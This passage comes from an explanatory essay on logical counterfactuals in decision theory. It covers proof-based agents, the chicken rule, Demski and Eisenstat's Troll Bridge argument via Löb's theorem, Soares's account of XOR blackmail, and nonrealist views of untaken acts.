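No algorithm can determine for every statement whether PA proves it, so the procedure needs an oracle that always answers such questions correctly. Soares and Fallenstein accept this requirement because they want to define the best act, not write a practical program. According to Slepnev, an earlier version searched for proofs up to a fixed length, but nothing in the problem determined what that length should be.

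Even with an oracle, PA may prove nothing useful about an act. This can happen when other agents are searching for proofs of what the first agent will do. Slepnev's agent gives up if any act has no provable payoff, and he had no good solution for games where the players' positions differ.

Chance causes a simpler difficulty. Against the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, cooperating can bring 2 or 0 and defecting can bring 1 or 3. Neither act has a provable payoff, so Soares and Fallenstein's agent ends at step 4 and takes the alphabetically first act. If E() instead calculated the *expected* payoff, PA could prove the values 1.6 and 1.4, matching the graph with an arrow from N to O, but only if the programmer had written O's dependence on N into E().

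Uncertainty about mathematics is harder to include. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an agent would then condition on A() = a instead of looking for proofs, but that event has probability zero for any act the agent has ruled out. The agent could play chicken by taking any act it gives probability zero, though Benson-Tilsen warns that in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when agents keep their properties over time. They turn to versions of UDT that maximise expected utility, because Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their acts are good.

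### Troll Bridge

Ruling out spurious proofs does not remove every problem with proof search. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, an agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a "dumb" reason, such as unsound logic. The payoffs are:

- −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent
- 10 if the agent crosses and PA is consistent
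- 0 if the agent does not cross

The agent takes the act with the highest provable payoff. The following argument can be formalised in PA:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. Not crossing provably brings 0, so the agent must have found a proof that crossing brings 0 or 10.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for the act that the agent takes, so PA is inconsistent.
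4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing brings −10.

The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge. Yet if PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, a program that always crossed without proving anything would get 10. The chicken rule does not help, because the argument proves that the agent would cross if and only if PA were inconsistent, which is weaker than proving that it will not cross.

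Demski finds it understandable that the agent does not cross, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that PA is consistent. He objects to its reasoning, because the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed but is instead certain that the bridge would blow up, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A reader replied that the reasoning seems sane. If the agent crosses, the reader argued, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system could do. Demski compared this to chess, where a player should work out where a move leads without first assuming that only a fool would make it. Otherwise the player might reason in a circle, avoiding the move because it looks foolish and judging it foolish only because they avoid it.

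In a second version, the agent uses probabilities and can weigh risks. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, stays if it assigns probability zero to staying, and otherwise maximises expected utility. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If the agent were certain that crossing brings −10, it would cross only under the first rule, so crossing would bring −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can again prove that crossing brings −10, so it does not cross.

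The agent refuses to cross however small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were only 0.000001, an agent that put the risk at 1% should expect about 9.9 from crossing, so in this case the refusal itself is a mistake. Demski adds that an agent based on a logical inductor might cross safely many times, receiving 10 each time, and then stop when it found the proof.

Demski compares the problem to the smoking lesion, in which an evidential agent avoids smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. In a graph of the problem, K is whether PA is consistent and N is the output of the agent's algorithm. An inconsistency could make the agent cross, so an arrow runs from K to N. The intervention do(N = cross) cuts this arrow and leaves the probability of K unchanged. If the agent thinks PA is 99% likely to be consistent, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, and it crosses. Proof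 search cannot cut the arrow, because "crossing → PA is inconsistent" is a legitimate premise whichever fact depends on the other. The graph gives the better answer because its author has already decided that the agent's output does not affect arithmetic.

According to Demski, agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the rule causes the problem at the bridge. Eisenstat originally aimed the argument at proposals that rank suppositions by proof length, which have the same difficulty. Demski suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals may solve the problem, or that it may be too hard to solve.

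### Making the rejected options inconsistent

If a deterministic agent can take only one act, choosing cannot mean picking one of several possible worlds. Soares describes choice differently in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an unnamed correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepts that every option except the one the agent takes is inconsistent with a full enough description of the agent and its surroundings. He thinks this inconsistency gives the agent control. A programmer writes a decision algorithm so that returning a bad option would be a contradiction, just as someone writes tax software so that the computer cannot run it correctly without completing the tax return.

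He applies this to XOR blackmail, the problem of the letter about termites. The homeowner's response to the letter determines which situations are possible:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

It is inconsistent for her to have both the letter and termites if she would pay, or to have the letter without termites if she would refuse. Soares concludes that she should refuse, as FDT recommends.

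The correspondent objected that once she has the letter, paying puts her in the world without termites. Soares replied that the predictor has to imagine her holding the letter in a house without termites to find out what she would do. If she would refuse, that scenario contradicts itself, and the predictor can't send the letter unless there are termites. In his words, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked".

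This explains why a sensible agent may reason about impossible situations, but not which situation it should make inconsistent. Whether the agent takes $5 or $10, it makes taking the other amount inconsistent, so to choose between them it must already know what each choice would lead to. Soares's solution to XOR blackmail likewise assumes that the homeowner controls whether the letter arrives but not whether she has termites. The four consistent situations alone do not establish this, because paying and having the letter together imply that there are no termites. A graph would make this assumption explicit by omitting any arrow from her decision to the termites.

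### Choosing without facts about the untaken act

Counterfactual nonrealists, who deny that there is any fact about what an untaken act would have led to, can still explain how an agent chooses. *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* gives an account in which only the agent's actual sequence of acts and observations exists. Before choosing, the agent does not know which act it will perform, so it can consider what follows from taking each one and choose the act with the highest guaranteed expected utility. Taylor regards proof-based UDT as basically this approach.

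The conditionals are useful only while the agent does not know its choice. Once it knows what its program returns, every conditional about the other act is true, whereas an intervention on N still gives a single answer.

Taylor objects that nonrealism also makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, because they may know different things. For example, the observer who uses set theory can prove the conditional "if the agent defects, the payoff is 3", but the agent who uses PA cannot, although both reason correctly. Policy-dependent source code appeals to Taylor partly because it gives agents a common standard.

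Demski suggests that nonrealists use conditional beliefs instead of material conditionals. The usual definition of conditional probability, as one probability divided by another, doesn't block the argument at the bridge, so he proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. An agent could then have a definite belief about what follows if it crosses, even if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Demski claims that such an agent could avoid both the $5 mistake and the argument at the bridge. But it would need some way to arrive at these basic beliefs, just as a modeller needs some way to choose the equations that remain after an intervention.

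Arbital describes a more permissive position, which holds that a description of a world where the agent took another act can't be true or false, because no such world exists. The agent may therefore imagine the untaken acts in whatever way makes it richest, as long as what it imagines for the act it does take matches reality. For example, an agent in Parfit's hitchhiker problem can say that if it refused to pay, it would already have died in the desert.

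That requirement is too weak to prevent the $5 mistake. An agent that takes the $5 and believes the $10 would have brought nothing is still right about what taking the $5 brings. On this view, there is no fact about what the agent would have received by taking the $10, so we can't use one to argue that it could have been richer. We can still compare it with a different program that takes the $10 and gets $10.
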